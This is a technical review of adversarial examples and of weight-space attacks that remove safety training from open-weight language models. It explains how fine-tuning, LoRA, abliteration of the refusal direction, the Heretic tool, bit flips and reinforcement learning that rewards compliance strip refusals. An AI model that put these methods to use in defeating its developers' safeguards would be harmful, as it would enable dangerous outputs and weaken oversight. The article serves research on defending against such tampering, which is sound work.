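# Adversarial examples and attacks on model weights: which lessons carry over to safety-trained models and which do not

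## Adversarial examples, safety training and access to weights

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually only slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or forbidden output. Researchers have studied such inputs since about 2013, mostly on programs that label images, and have produced a shared vocabulary, a few standard algorithms and many failed defences. Language models made a second kind of attack important. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests or to lack certain hazardous knowledge, and that training works by changing the model's weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who can change the weights can try to remove the refusals without a cleverly worded prompt. Attacks that change only the model's input are input-space attacks, and those that change its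 weights are weight-space attacks.

### The standard attack on images

Researchers developed most of the theory for a simple case, a classifier that takes a picture and returns a label. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner count an altered picture as an adversarial example if it is close to the original under some measure of distance and the classifier labels it wrongly. Without the distance condition the problem is trivial, since an attacker could swap in a different picture.

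The usual measure of distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. If x is the original picture, written as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and x′ is the altered one, the attacker must keep every entry of x′ within ε of the matching entry of x. A common choice for ε is 0.031, or 8 steps on a scale of 256 brightness levels, which a person will hardly notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat this limit as a stand-in for visual similarity and concede that better stand-ins would be worth having. The limit, called the attacker's perturbation budget, and a statement of what the attacker knows together make up the threat model. In the "white-box" version, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights, but cannot change them.

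Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced an attack that takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here y is the correct label, θ is all the weights, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. Training lowers the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, ∇ₓ L, has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The sign function replaces each entry with +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. So every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. Values that leave the valid range are then set to its nearest edge, a step that *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, calls value-clipping.

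The sizes of the gradients can be discarded because, for small changes, the loss rises by roughly the sum, over all pixel values, of gradient times change. Each change can be anything from −ε to +ε regardless of the others, so the sum is largest when every pixel value moves the full distance ε in the direction that raises the loss. Even a pixel value with a tiny gradient adds a little, and moving it doesn't restrict how far the others can move, because the limit applies to the largest change rather than the total.

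The same sum explains why such small changes do so much damage. In a model that only multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, the attack shifts the output by ε · m · n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of entries in the input. With ε at 0.007, m at 0.01 and 150,000 entries (about what a small colour photograph contains), the output moves by 10.5, though each entry contributes only 0.00007 on average. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way, and the attack's success supported that view. At ε = 0.007, they changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a well-known image classifier, from "panda" to "gibbon". On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used a much larger ε of 0.25, and one of their networks misread 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%.

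An attacker who wants a particular wrong label can change the input to lower the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), another review, describes this targeted version as a single step of gradient descent.

A single step relies on the gradient at the starting point, and that gradient may be a poor guide further out. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and works out a fresh gradient each time:

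xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵏ, y)) )

The superscript k counts the steps, α is the size of each one, and Π is the projection, which returns the picture to the permitted region after each step. For a per-pixel limit, the projection simply moves any value more than ε from its original to the nearest allowed value. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 of these steps.

PGD became the standard attack partly because of an experiment by Mądry and colleagues. They took five pictures and started PGD from 100,000 random points in the permitted region around each. The runs ended at many different altered pictures, but with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand the others too. The conjecture allows for rare inputs with much higher loss that gradients do not lead to.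 It also gives little assurance when a defence has made the gradients useless but successful attacks still exist, which is called gradient masking.

This definition fits language models only loosely. A prompt is a string of words or word fragments, so an attacker can't change it by 0.031, and attackers rarely care whether it looks odd to a human reader. Only the second condition still applies. An adversarial prompt, or jailbreak, is one that gets an answer the developer trained the model to withhold.

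### What safety training does

A language model first learns to predict the next word fragment in a very large amount of text. At this stage it will continue a dangerous request as readily as a harmless one. In refusal training, which comes next, developers collect harmful requests, pair them with refusals and train the model to produce those refusals. They usually add a round of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. Complying with a harmful request gets a low grade, and so does refusing an innocent question.

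All of this changes the weights, unlike the filters that many companies run around a model to screen requests and answers. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, used both. According to a news report by Baptista and Chen on GLM-5.3, the company trained the model to reject malicious tasks and also built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work.

A refusing model still holds the knowledge it declines to share. Unlearning aims at the knowledge itself. The developer assembles one set of texts on the hazardous subject and another of ordinary material, then trains the model to do badly on the first while still doing well on the second. In its simplest form the training minimises

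R(θ) − λ · F(θ)

where R is the model's average loss on the ordinary texts, F is its average loss on the texts to forget, and λ sets how much weight forgetting gets. Other versions leave the output loss alone and scramble the model's internal signals whenever the hazardous subject comes up. Either way the developer ends up with a model that performs badly on questions about the subject. Whether the knowledge has gone or has only become hard to reach is a separate matter, and the evidence is not encouraging. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey of unsolved problems, conclude that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. That is one reason some developers filter hazardous text out of the training data before the model ever sees it.

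### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Refusal training and unlearning are both fine-tuning in this sense, and so is the most common way of undoing them. One step looks like this:

θ ← θ − γ · ∇θ L(θ, x, y)

For a language model, x is a prompt, y is the response that the trainer wants, and γ is a small step size. Fine-tuning closely resembles the attack on images, since both use the same sort of loss and compute its gradient by backpropagation. The difference is that an input-space attack changes x and holds θ fixed, while fine-tuning changes θ and holds x fixed. In malicious fine-tuning, the attacker picks examples meant to remove the safeguards, but Casper and colleagues cite studies in which ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning also brought back harmful behaviour.

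Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes the job much cheaper. Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W and learns a separate change to add to it:

W′ = W + B · A

If W is a p × q matrix, B is p × r and A is r × q, with r far smaller than p or q. The product B · A has the same shape as W, but its rank is at most r. The change therefore depends on at most r independent features of the layer's input and can shift the layer's output in at most r independent directions. One of the two small matrices starts at zero, so training begins from the model exactly as released.

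A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. With r = 16, B and A together have 131,072, or less than 1% as many. LoRA limits the number of directions in which a matrix can change but not how far it can change along them, so setting a low rank is not equivalent to setting a small ε.

### Where an attack can act

Besides the input and the weights, an attacker can also target a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model runs. Activations depend on the prompt and are gone when the computation ends. An activation-space attack changes them during the run without changing the prompt or the stored weights. Goodfellow and colleagues asked early on whether training should perturb the hidden layers instead of the input image, and found that in some networks the activations grew very large, so the perturbation had little effect.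 In language models, the best-known target is the refusal direction, a direction in the activations whose removal largely stops the model from refusing.

These attacks differ in how long they last. An adversarial prompt works for one conversation. A change to the activations has to be reapplied on every run. A change to the weights is made once and then affects every prompt from every user of the altered model, including anyone who gets a copy of the file. Casper and colleagues call such modifications tampering, and the word here means any change to weights or activations that weakens a model's safeguards.

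Anyone who can type a prompt can attempt an input-space attack. Far fewer people can access the weights of a closed model such as ChatGPT or Claude, which users reach only through the developer's service. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. They can easily switch off the filters that came with it, no company sees what the model is doing, and the developer cannot recall it. Casper and colleagues illustrate the last point with two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI returned users to the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

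Customers of a fine-tuning service have narrower access. They upload training examples, the developer runs the training on its own machines, and the customers use the resulting model without ever holding its weights. The developer can inspect the examples and watch how customers use the model. This helps, but in several of the studies that Casper and colleagues cite, researchers got past safeguards through such services. A third route is to flip individual bits of the stored weights, which an attacker can do without permission by corrupting the memory of the machine running the model.

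Casper and colleagues see no complete defence against someone who downloads the model. In their view, enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make undoing them sufficiently difficult.

### Modified models in circulation

By late 2026, hobbyists as well as researchers were routinely removing models' safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explained the subject to a general audience in October 2026. A month later, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the AI news site Transformer, that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, had hosted more than 6,500 models in July tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". Abliteration is a direct edit that stops a model from writing to its refusal direction,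 and Heretic is a program that automates the removal. Casper had found about 7,000 such models by searching the site for "uncensored" and "abliterated", as he reported in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from around the end of 2025.

These are keyword counts, and a label on a web page is weak evidence about what a model will do. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) is the most careful attempt to sort the models. It collected 17,727 candidate entries published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026 and used an AI classifier to sort them. The classifier tied 12,360 to the removal of safeguards. Of these, 8,164 were compressed copies of models that somebody else had already modified, and 3,471 were originals. The number of originals is probably the best guide to how often people have removed safeguards themselves, though no human checked the sorting and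 an entry is not always a distinct model. People published about 89 originals a month before Heretic appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

Modified models do not comply with every unsafe request. In a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj, cited by 10a Labs, they complied with 74.1%. Not everyone who wants such a model means harm. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications built on these models, and the classifier marked a quarter as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told Stokel-Walker that his tool merely "turns a model into an answering machine".

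How much this matters depends on what the underlying models can do, and open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models did as well on hacking tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. A later open-weight model, GLM-5.3, went further. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the AI company Anthropic, found that the model could build complete software exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Stokel-Walker reports that once the researchers had removed its safety restrictions, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests.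 Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it sells a competing closed model, but the result is in line with what others have found on earlier open-weight models.

Developers who want their safeguards to survive release therefore face an attacker much like the one that image researchers have studied for over a decade, who knows the whole model and can compute its gradients. However, the limit ε on changes to an input has no obvious counterpart for changes to weights. The attacker also needs the altered model to keep complying with requests they have not thought of yet, whereas an altered image only has to fool a classifier once. Because of these differences, some findings about altered inputs may not hold when the attacker alters the model itself.

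## What limits an attacker who can change the weights

The limit ε on changes to a picture kept them hard to see and also helped define what counted as a mistake. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, that a small enough change shouldn't alter what the picture shows, so a classifier that changes its answer has made a mistake. Without the limit, an attacker could replace a cat with a dog, and the classifier would be right to change its answer.

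Researchers knew that limiting the size of an attacker's changes to an input was a simplification. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained that papers on defences had mostly studied toy games and had not described what real attackers could and could not do. Carlini and colleagues concede that the limit matches real threats badly, but defend it because it is precise enough to measure and because a classifier that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. They also mention that size is irrelevant when someone disguises a malicious program, because the attacker can rewrite as much of the program as they like, provided that it still does its damage.

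An attacker who changes weights also has little need to keep the change small. Nobody looks through billions of numbers for signs of a change, and the person running the altered model is often the one who altered it. Weights, unlike images, have no true label that a small change would preserve. If a model gives instructions for a weapon, the answer is harmful whether the attacker changed one weight or all of them. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the same point about prompts in *Position*, which argues that research on attacking and defending language models has stalled. The model should never produce the forbidden output, they argue, so the distance from some original prompt doesn't matter. They add that work on image classifiers never allowed the attacker to train the model, because such an attacker could train it to be inaccurate.

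### Capability and resources

Wrecking a language model is just as easy, but it doesn't help an attacker who wants useful answers to harmful requests. Filling the weight file with random numbers removes the refusals along with all of the model's capabilities, and this attacker needs the model to stay capable. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study of defences that slow down fine-tuning, therefore counts an attack as a failure if it doubles the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text. TamperBench, a suite of tampering tests, also limits how much capability an attack may destroy.

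It is less clear which capabilities should count. Rando and colleagues point out that attackers don't need to preserve a model's general abilities if they can still get the harmful information they want. A model that can no longer use French or do arithmetic may still explain a laboratory procedure correctly. A limit based on a test of general abilities would therefore exclude some attacks that work in practice. Performance on the harmful task is a better measure, though it is harder to test safely.

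The attacker also has limited compute, data and skill. If enough fine-tuning undoes any safeguard, as Casper and colleagues concluded, a defence can only be judged against stated limits on these resources. Rosati and colleagues leave out attackers with the resources to train a comparable model from scratch, or to distil the released one (train a new model to imitate its outputs). That seems reasonable, since such attackers have little need to break the safeguards on somebody else's model.

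An attacker's budget cannot be defined by training steps alone, because a skilled attacker achieves more with each step. Rosati and colleagues tried to restore hazardous biology knowledge to a model protected by a published defence. With a learning rate (the step size in fine-tuning) of 0.000001, the model still answered only 31% of the test questions correctly after 510 steps. With a learning rate ten times higher, it passed 60% in about 66 steps. An attacker who tries several learning rates will quickly find that the higher one works better.

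Budgets have another weakness that ε does not, which is that only the first attacker has to pay. Anyone else can copy the modified weights. If a safeguard costs a million dollars to remove, it protects the public only until someone spends that much and posts the result. For an open-weight model, the relevant budget is therefore that of the best-equipped attacker who is willing to share the modified weights.

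### Why distance between weights is a poor measure

A defender might still hope to say how far the weights must move before the safeguards fail. A network with only two weights shows what goes wrong:

f(x) = w₂ · relu(w₁ · x)

The function relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. For positive x and positive w₁, the network returns w₁ · w₂ · x, which equals x with weights (1, 1) and also with weights (10, 0.1). The two networks give the same output for every input.

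Edits of the same size can have very different effects. Lowering w₂ by 0.1 in each network leaves the first with weights (1, 0.9), so it returns 0.9x instead of x, and the second with weights (10, 0), so it returns 0 for every input. A large edit can also have no effect. Going from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) covers a distance of √(9² + 0.9²), or about 9.04, without changing any output.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved the general version in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. In a relu network, you can multiply one layer's weights by a positive number α and divide the next layer's by α without changing any output. They were examining a popular theory that networks work better on new data if small changes to their weights hardly raise the loss. They showed that rescaling can make a network as sensitive to small changes as you like without altering what it computes. Rescaling also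 affects training. *Path-SGD* (2015), which describes a training method designed to avoid this problem, includes a pair of equivalent networks that compute very different functions after one ordinary update.

Any guarantee of the form "safe within radius r" has this problem. In the small example, with α at least 1, the nearest weights that give zero output are 1/α away from (α, 1/α). The radius is 1 for (1, 1), 0.1 for (10, 0.1) and 0.001 for (1000, 0.001), although all three networks return x. So r depends on which weights represent the function, and a larger r need not mean a safer model.

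Measuring the change to each weight as a percentage would fix the example, since w₂ lost 10% of its value in one network and 100% in the other. It would not fix the wider problem, because an attacker can ignore a percentage limit too. Dinh and colleagues say the real aim is to control the change in the model's behaviour. For safeguards, this means considering capability again, because the attacker wants to change how the model treats harmful requests and keep its other behaviour the same.

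### Certificates for inputs and for weights

For images, researchers can sometimes prove that no small change will succeed. The most widely used method, randomized smoothing, makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Moving the original picture slightly moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote can't shift much. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of the copies (more than half) gets the winning label, no picture closer than

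σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can lose the vote. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, and distance is the square root of the summed squared changes. If 84% of the noisy copies come out as "cat", the guaranteed radius is about σ. In practice the defender estimates p from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, applied randomized smoothing to weights to protect watermarks, which are odd behaviours that an owner trains into a model to prove later that somebody stole it. The owner picks some "trigger" images, gives them wrong labels and trains the model to reproduce those labels. A thief wants to train the behaviour out while keeping the model useful, much as an attacker wants to train out refusals.

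Their test adds noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the weights, measures each copy's accuracy on the trigger images and takes the median. They proved that if the weights move by less than ε, the new median can't be lower than the Φ(−ε/σ) percentile of the accuracies measured from the original weights. With σ and ε both equal to 1, that is about the 16th percentile. In the best case on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they could guarantee trigger accuracy of at least 51% for any change of up to 1, but only 5% for changes of up to 1.2.

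Bansal and colleagues then asked how large a certified radius would have to be to be useful. When they ran PGD on the weights, a worst-case change of 1.8 cut the network's ordinary accuracy to 8.4%, which is no better than guessing. A radius of 1 is substantial by that measure but small compared with ordinary fine-tuning, which moved the weights by 2.85 in one pass through the data at a low learning rate and by 19.93 at a rate ten times higher. Fine-tuning can move the weights that far because it follows directions that suit the task, whereas PGD looks for the most damaging direction. The researchers estimated that at the lower rate an attacker would leave the certified region within a third to a half of a pass.

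The certificate also depends on whoever runs the model adding noise. In image classification, the defender runs the classifier and can add it. The owner of a watermark can do the same when checking a suspect model. But an attacker who wants to remove refusals runs the altered model and has no reason to add noise. The watermark results suggest that this matters a great deal. After 50 passes of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, trigger accuracy was still 100% under the noisy test. When Bansal and colleagues queried the same kind of model without added noise, it was between 9% and 11%, about what guessing would give.

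Model size is another obstacle. *Cert-LAS* (2026), a paper on watermarks for image generators, notes that earlier certificates of this kind suit small classifiers but do not carry over directly to text-to-image models.

### The smallest change that alters an answer

Instead of adding noise, one can calculate how far the weights must move before an answer changes. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications*, published in January 2026, solved this exactly for changes to a single layer. Suppose that z is the list of numbers entering the layer, and that the layer's output must change by d to produce the desired answer. The smallest change to the weight matrix W that achieves this has size

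‖ΔW‖ = ‖d‖ / ‖z‖

where the bars stand for the square root of the summed squares. Layers that receive large inputs therefore need only small edits. When the attacker wants to change the answers to several inputs, the formula uses a matrix of all their z's, and the rank of the smallest edit is at most the number of inputs whose answers change. This fits with the success of LoRA, which allows only low-rank changes. The result assumes that the layers after the edited one can be run backwards near the current output, which large language models do not strictly satisfy.

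Evans and Tanner also proved a looser bound that covers every layer at once and needs no such assumption. It uses the margin, meaning the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label, and a parameter-space Lipschitz constant K, the largest rate at which the scores can move as the weights move. Any change Δθ that alters the predicted label must satisfy

‖Δθ‖ ≥ margin / (√2 · K)

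For one image and a ResNet-18 network, a common image classifier, the margin was 2.55 and K was about 564, so no change to the weights smaller than about 0.0032 could alter the label. This bound was tested by pruning, which sets a share of the weights to zero. Pruning 10% of the weights moved them by 0.0020 and did not change the label, as the bound requires. The label first changed when 17% were pruned, which moved the weights by 0.0914, nearly 30 times the bound.

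The inequality applies to fine-tuning as much as to pruning, because the proof doesn't depend on how the weights moved. In principle, it guarantees that fine-tuning can't flip that answer before the weights have moved by the stated distance. In practice, this assurance is weak. Evans and Tanner estimated K at the network's current weights, and K may be larger nearby, so the figure of 0.0032 is an estimate rather than a strict certificate. The guarantee also applies to only one input, whereas a safeguard has to hold for every harmful prompt, including those nobody has written yet. Finally, fine-tuning moves the weights this far almost at once. The ResNet-18 that Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned on the same kind of images moved about 900 times as far in one pass.

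Defenders can't easily increase the distance an attacker must move the weights. Rosati and colleagues observe that a pre-trained model is already close to good solutions for most new tasks, and that attempts to move it further from the harmful ones have not worked. A guaranteed radius, the distance the weights can move without changing a prediction, can also grow without making the model safer. For example, multiplying a classifier's final layer by 100 multiplies every margin by 100 but leaves every predicted label the same. If the attacker may change only that layer, the guaranteed radius also becomes 100 times larger, but the attacker can compensate by taking larger steps.

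Evans and Tanner applied their methods to Phi-2, a small language model, but only to ask how far a user could compress it before its answers changed. In that setting, they describe the single-layer formula as a tool for finding sensitive layers, not a formal certificate.

### Accidents and determined attackers

Weak guarantees may still be useful when nobody is trying to break the model. For example, a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model for customer service may remove its refusals without meaning to. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) tries to explain why training a model on mathematics problems can break its safety guardrails. It proposes that the first updates hardly change the weights in the directions that matter for safety, but that gradient descent moves them in those directions as training continues.

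Rosati and colleagues distinguish a "safety regime", in which the loss of safeguards is accidental, from a "security regime", in which a motivated attacker wants them gone. A defence is good enough for the safety regime if standard fine-tuning with ordinary settings leaves the refusals in place, or fails in a way the user will notice. In the security regime, the attacker will change the settings, the training method or the structure of the model until something works. Rosati and colleagues prove that an informed attacker can undo their own defence, spectral reparameterization, by making the model larger. They think such obstacles would deter attackers with little skill or money but would not stop a state developing weapons.

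Some papers test a defence on accidents and then describe it as protection against attack. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) describes its method more carefully. It makes safety training less sensitive to small weight changes, and its stated aim is to reduce unintended unsafe behaviour.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

A threat model for the security regime can describe the attacker's resources without limiting distance. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took this approach at OpenAI before the company released gpt-oss-120b, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Their attacker has technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but can't train a model of this quality from scratch. They then played the attacker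 themselves, using OpenAI's training system.

The researchers first used a further round of reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals. Rewarding it for complying with unsafe prompts brought refusals close to zero and preserved its scores on general benchmarks, with only mild adjustment of the training settings. They then tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it expert questions, along with laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions, with access to a terminal and a browser.

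Biology scores rose substantially, partly because the altered model no longer refused. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused them all, while the altered model beat the expert baseline. The altered model still fell short of experts at finding faults in protocols. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on one of OpenAI's internal biology tests and lower on the others. Hacking scores barely changed. The released model had never refused those tasks, and most of its failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too early. In simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

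OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" capability, OpenAI's threshold for serious risk, in either field. OpenAI released the model because it was reassured by how little the altered version could do, even without refusals. The refusals played almost no part in that decision, since the test assumed that an attacker would remove them and then showed that removing them was easy.

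This approach is more useful than any radius, but it proves less. A certificate covers every change within its limit, including those nobody has thought of, while Wallace and colleagues tried only the methods they knew. They list ways a real attacker might do better, such as using more data, building better tools around the model or training it further on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also compared their altered model with rival open-weight models without fine-tuning the rivals, which understates what those models could do. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, though it made the test harder to pass by using its own best methods against its own model. The results date from August 2025, and an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, has since built complete exploits on its own.

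### Where a limit on size still makes sense

Some changes to weights do have a natural size. Quantization, which shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, rounds every weight to the nearest permitted value. Unless a weight lies outside the permitted range, the error can't exceed half the gap between neighbouring values. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, studied limits of this sort, in which no weight moves by more than ε. If only the final layer changes, the gap between two labels' scores can shift by at most

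2 · ε · Σ|zᵢ|

where the zᵢ are the numbers entering that layer. Each score is a sum of weights times inputs, so it moves by at most ε times the total size of the inputs, and the two scores may move in opposite directions. For earlier layers the bound also multiplies together the sizes of the later layers. Evans and Tanner consider it too pessimistic for that reason.

Small changes of this kind affect real safeguards. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) reports that both quantization and random noise in the weights made attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model from Meta, succeed more often. The damage was worse when the researchers stored both weights and activations in only 4 bits. An extra stage of training aimed at this weakness helped in most of the conditions they tried. Such tests take little compute, and they can reveal weaknesses an attacker could exploit, because an attacker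 can make any small change that could happen by accident. However, passing them is only weak evidence that a model's safeguards would survive fine-tuning.

A limit on the size of a weight change can also matter when the attacker acts before the user. Evans and Tanner trained models to behave normally until somebody compressed them. One image classifier gave the attacker's chosen label for 10% of the trigger images before compression and for 96% after a user reduced the rank of its final layer from 10 to 8. The user makes the final change here and knows roughly how large it is, so a bound on the smallest harmful change can help them decide how much compression to risk.

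Hardware faults are the clearest case. An attacker who corrupts the memory of a running machine may manage to flip only a few bits. The natural limit is the number of flips, since one flip can change a weight enormously. The rescaling objection also no longer holds, because faults and rounding errors act on the numbers as the machine stores them. A network stored as (1, 1) therefore tolerates an error of 0.1 better than the same network stored as (10, 0.1), and the defender can choose the first.

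## Small and sparse weight changes that carried over from attacks on classifiers

Some attackers have to keep their weight changes small or few, because they want to avoid detection or can corrupt only a little memory. The mathematics of these attacks is close to that of attacks on images, and researchers adapted several attacks on classifiers with little modification.

### The same sum for inputs and weights

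The comparison is easiest in the model that only multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

As in the attack on pictures, an attacker who may change each input by at most ε can raise the score by

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

An attacker who may change each weight by at most ε raises the weights on positive inputs and lowers the weights on negative ones. This time the score rises by

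ε · (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

The formula treats inputs and weights alike, so the stronger attack is the one whose sum contains the larger numbers. If the inputs are around 1 and the weights around 0.01, changing the weights by a given ε shifts the score 100 times as far as changing the inputs by ε. The same ε is also a far larger change relative to the weights than to the inputs, which is another sign that distance is a poor measure of an attack on weights.

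High dimension helps both attackers, because the shift they can cause grows in proportion to n. Suppose a model has 4,096 inputs of size 1 and weights of size 0.01 with random signs. Its score is typically about 0.64, because most of the positive and negative contributions cancel. Changing every weight by 0.001 can shift that score by about 4.1, because the attacker can choose the sign of each change so that they all push the score in the same direction.

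An attacker who changes weights has an advantage in a real layer, which produces many outputs at once. Each output has its own row of weights, so the attacker can push each one by the full amount, up or down. An attacker who changes the input must use the same changes for all the outputs, and a change that raises one may lower another.

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, extended the comparison to networks with many layers. In their upper bounds, the error starts as one of the two sums above, depending on whether the attacker changed the input or a layer's weights. In both cases, it then grows by at most the same fixed factor at each later layer. They also considered an attacker who changes both. In the simple model, this attacker gains the two sums plus up to n · ε₁ · ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the two limits, because the altered weights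 multiply the altered inputs.

### Why random noise does so little damage

The shift of 4.1 depends on the attacker choosing the direction of every change. If someone changes the same 4,096 weights by 0.001 each but picks the signs by tossing a coin, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.064. That shift is smaller by a factor of 64, the square root of 4,096.

The argument also works for a whole network, provided that the changes are small. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to all d weights, and let Δ be the change to those weights. The loss rises by roughly g · Δ. For a change of length r, the most damaging direction is along g, which raises the loss by r · ‖g‖. A random direction spreads its length evenly over d perpendicular directions, only one of which lies along g. On average, that one gets 1/d of the squared length, so the loss typically moves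 by only

r · ‖g‖ / √d

and is as likely to fall as to rise. For a model with 8 billion parameters, √d is about 90,000. To this approximation, noise must be 90,000 times as long as a well-aimed change to have the same effect.

The approximation ignores curvature, which matters more as the changes grow. Even when a model is at a minimum of the loss, large enough noise in its weights can raise the loss. Refusals should therefore survive a good deal of noise before they fail, but the amount they survive is a poor predictor of how well they would withstand a targeted change.

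### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how far a chat model's weights can move in a random direction before it stops refusing harmful requests. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna families. For each model, they drew a random direction, scaled it to match the size of the weights in each layer, and moved the weights along it by up to half that size. At each step they sent the model 80 harmful requests and counted the replies that contained no refusal phrase. All four models kept refusing within a range around their original weights, which Peng and colleagues call the "safety basin", and abruptly stopped refusing outside it.

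In their samples from Llama 2, the model still refused to write a guide to spreading computer viruses after its weights moved by a quarter of the layers' size in one direction. After an equal move in the opposite direction, it began to write the guide and could still solve a simple arithmetic problem. At half the layers' size, it produced gibberish in both directions. Random noise can therefore occasionally remove a model's refusals and leave it working, but the changes have to be very large.

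Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples was enough to remove most refusals. When Peng and colleagues trained the same Llama 2 model on 10 harmful examples, the share of 520 harmful requests it did not refuse rose from 0.2% to 85.2%. With 100 examples it reached 95.4%, but adding 100 safe examples to those 100 kept it at 0.2%. Peng and colleagues argue that harmful training moves a model out of its safety basin. Later measurements point to a small weight change in an unusual direction, rather than the large change this explanation suggests.

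Those measurements come from Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. They added noise to Qwen2.5-7B, a safety-trained model from Alibaba. Its safety score stayed perfect until the noise had a standard deviation of 0.001 per weight, and its mathematics score held until 0.0015. By a looser standard, under which the noisy model must still give safe replies at least 90% of the time on average, they put the edge of the basin at 0.003. Spread over about 7 billion weights, that is a distance of 251. They also measured how far several kinds of fine-tuning had moved the model:

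| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance from the original weights |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests | 0.071 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, at a low learning rate | 0.25 |
| The same at a higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| Official version for very long texts | 152 |
| Random noise at the edge of the basin | 251 |

The harmful fine-tuning moved the model about 1/3,500 of the distance to the edge of the basin. That distance alone doesn't show that the fine-tuning removed the refusals. But when Chen and colleagues moved the model further in the same direction, its refusals collapsed quickly while its scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up. The size of a basin measured with random noise therefore doesn't show how far an attacker has to move the weights.

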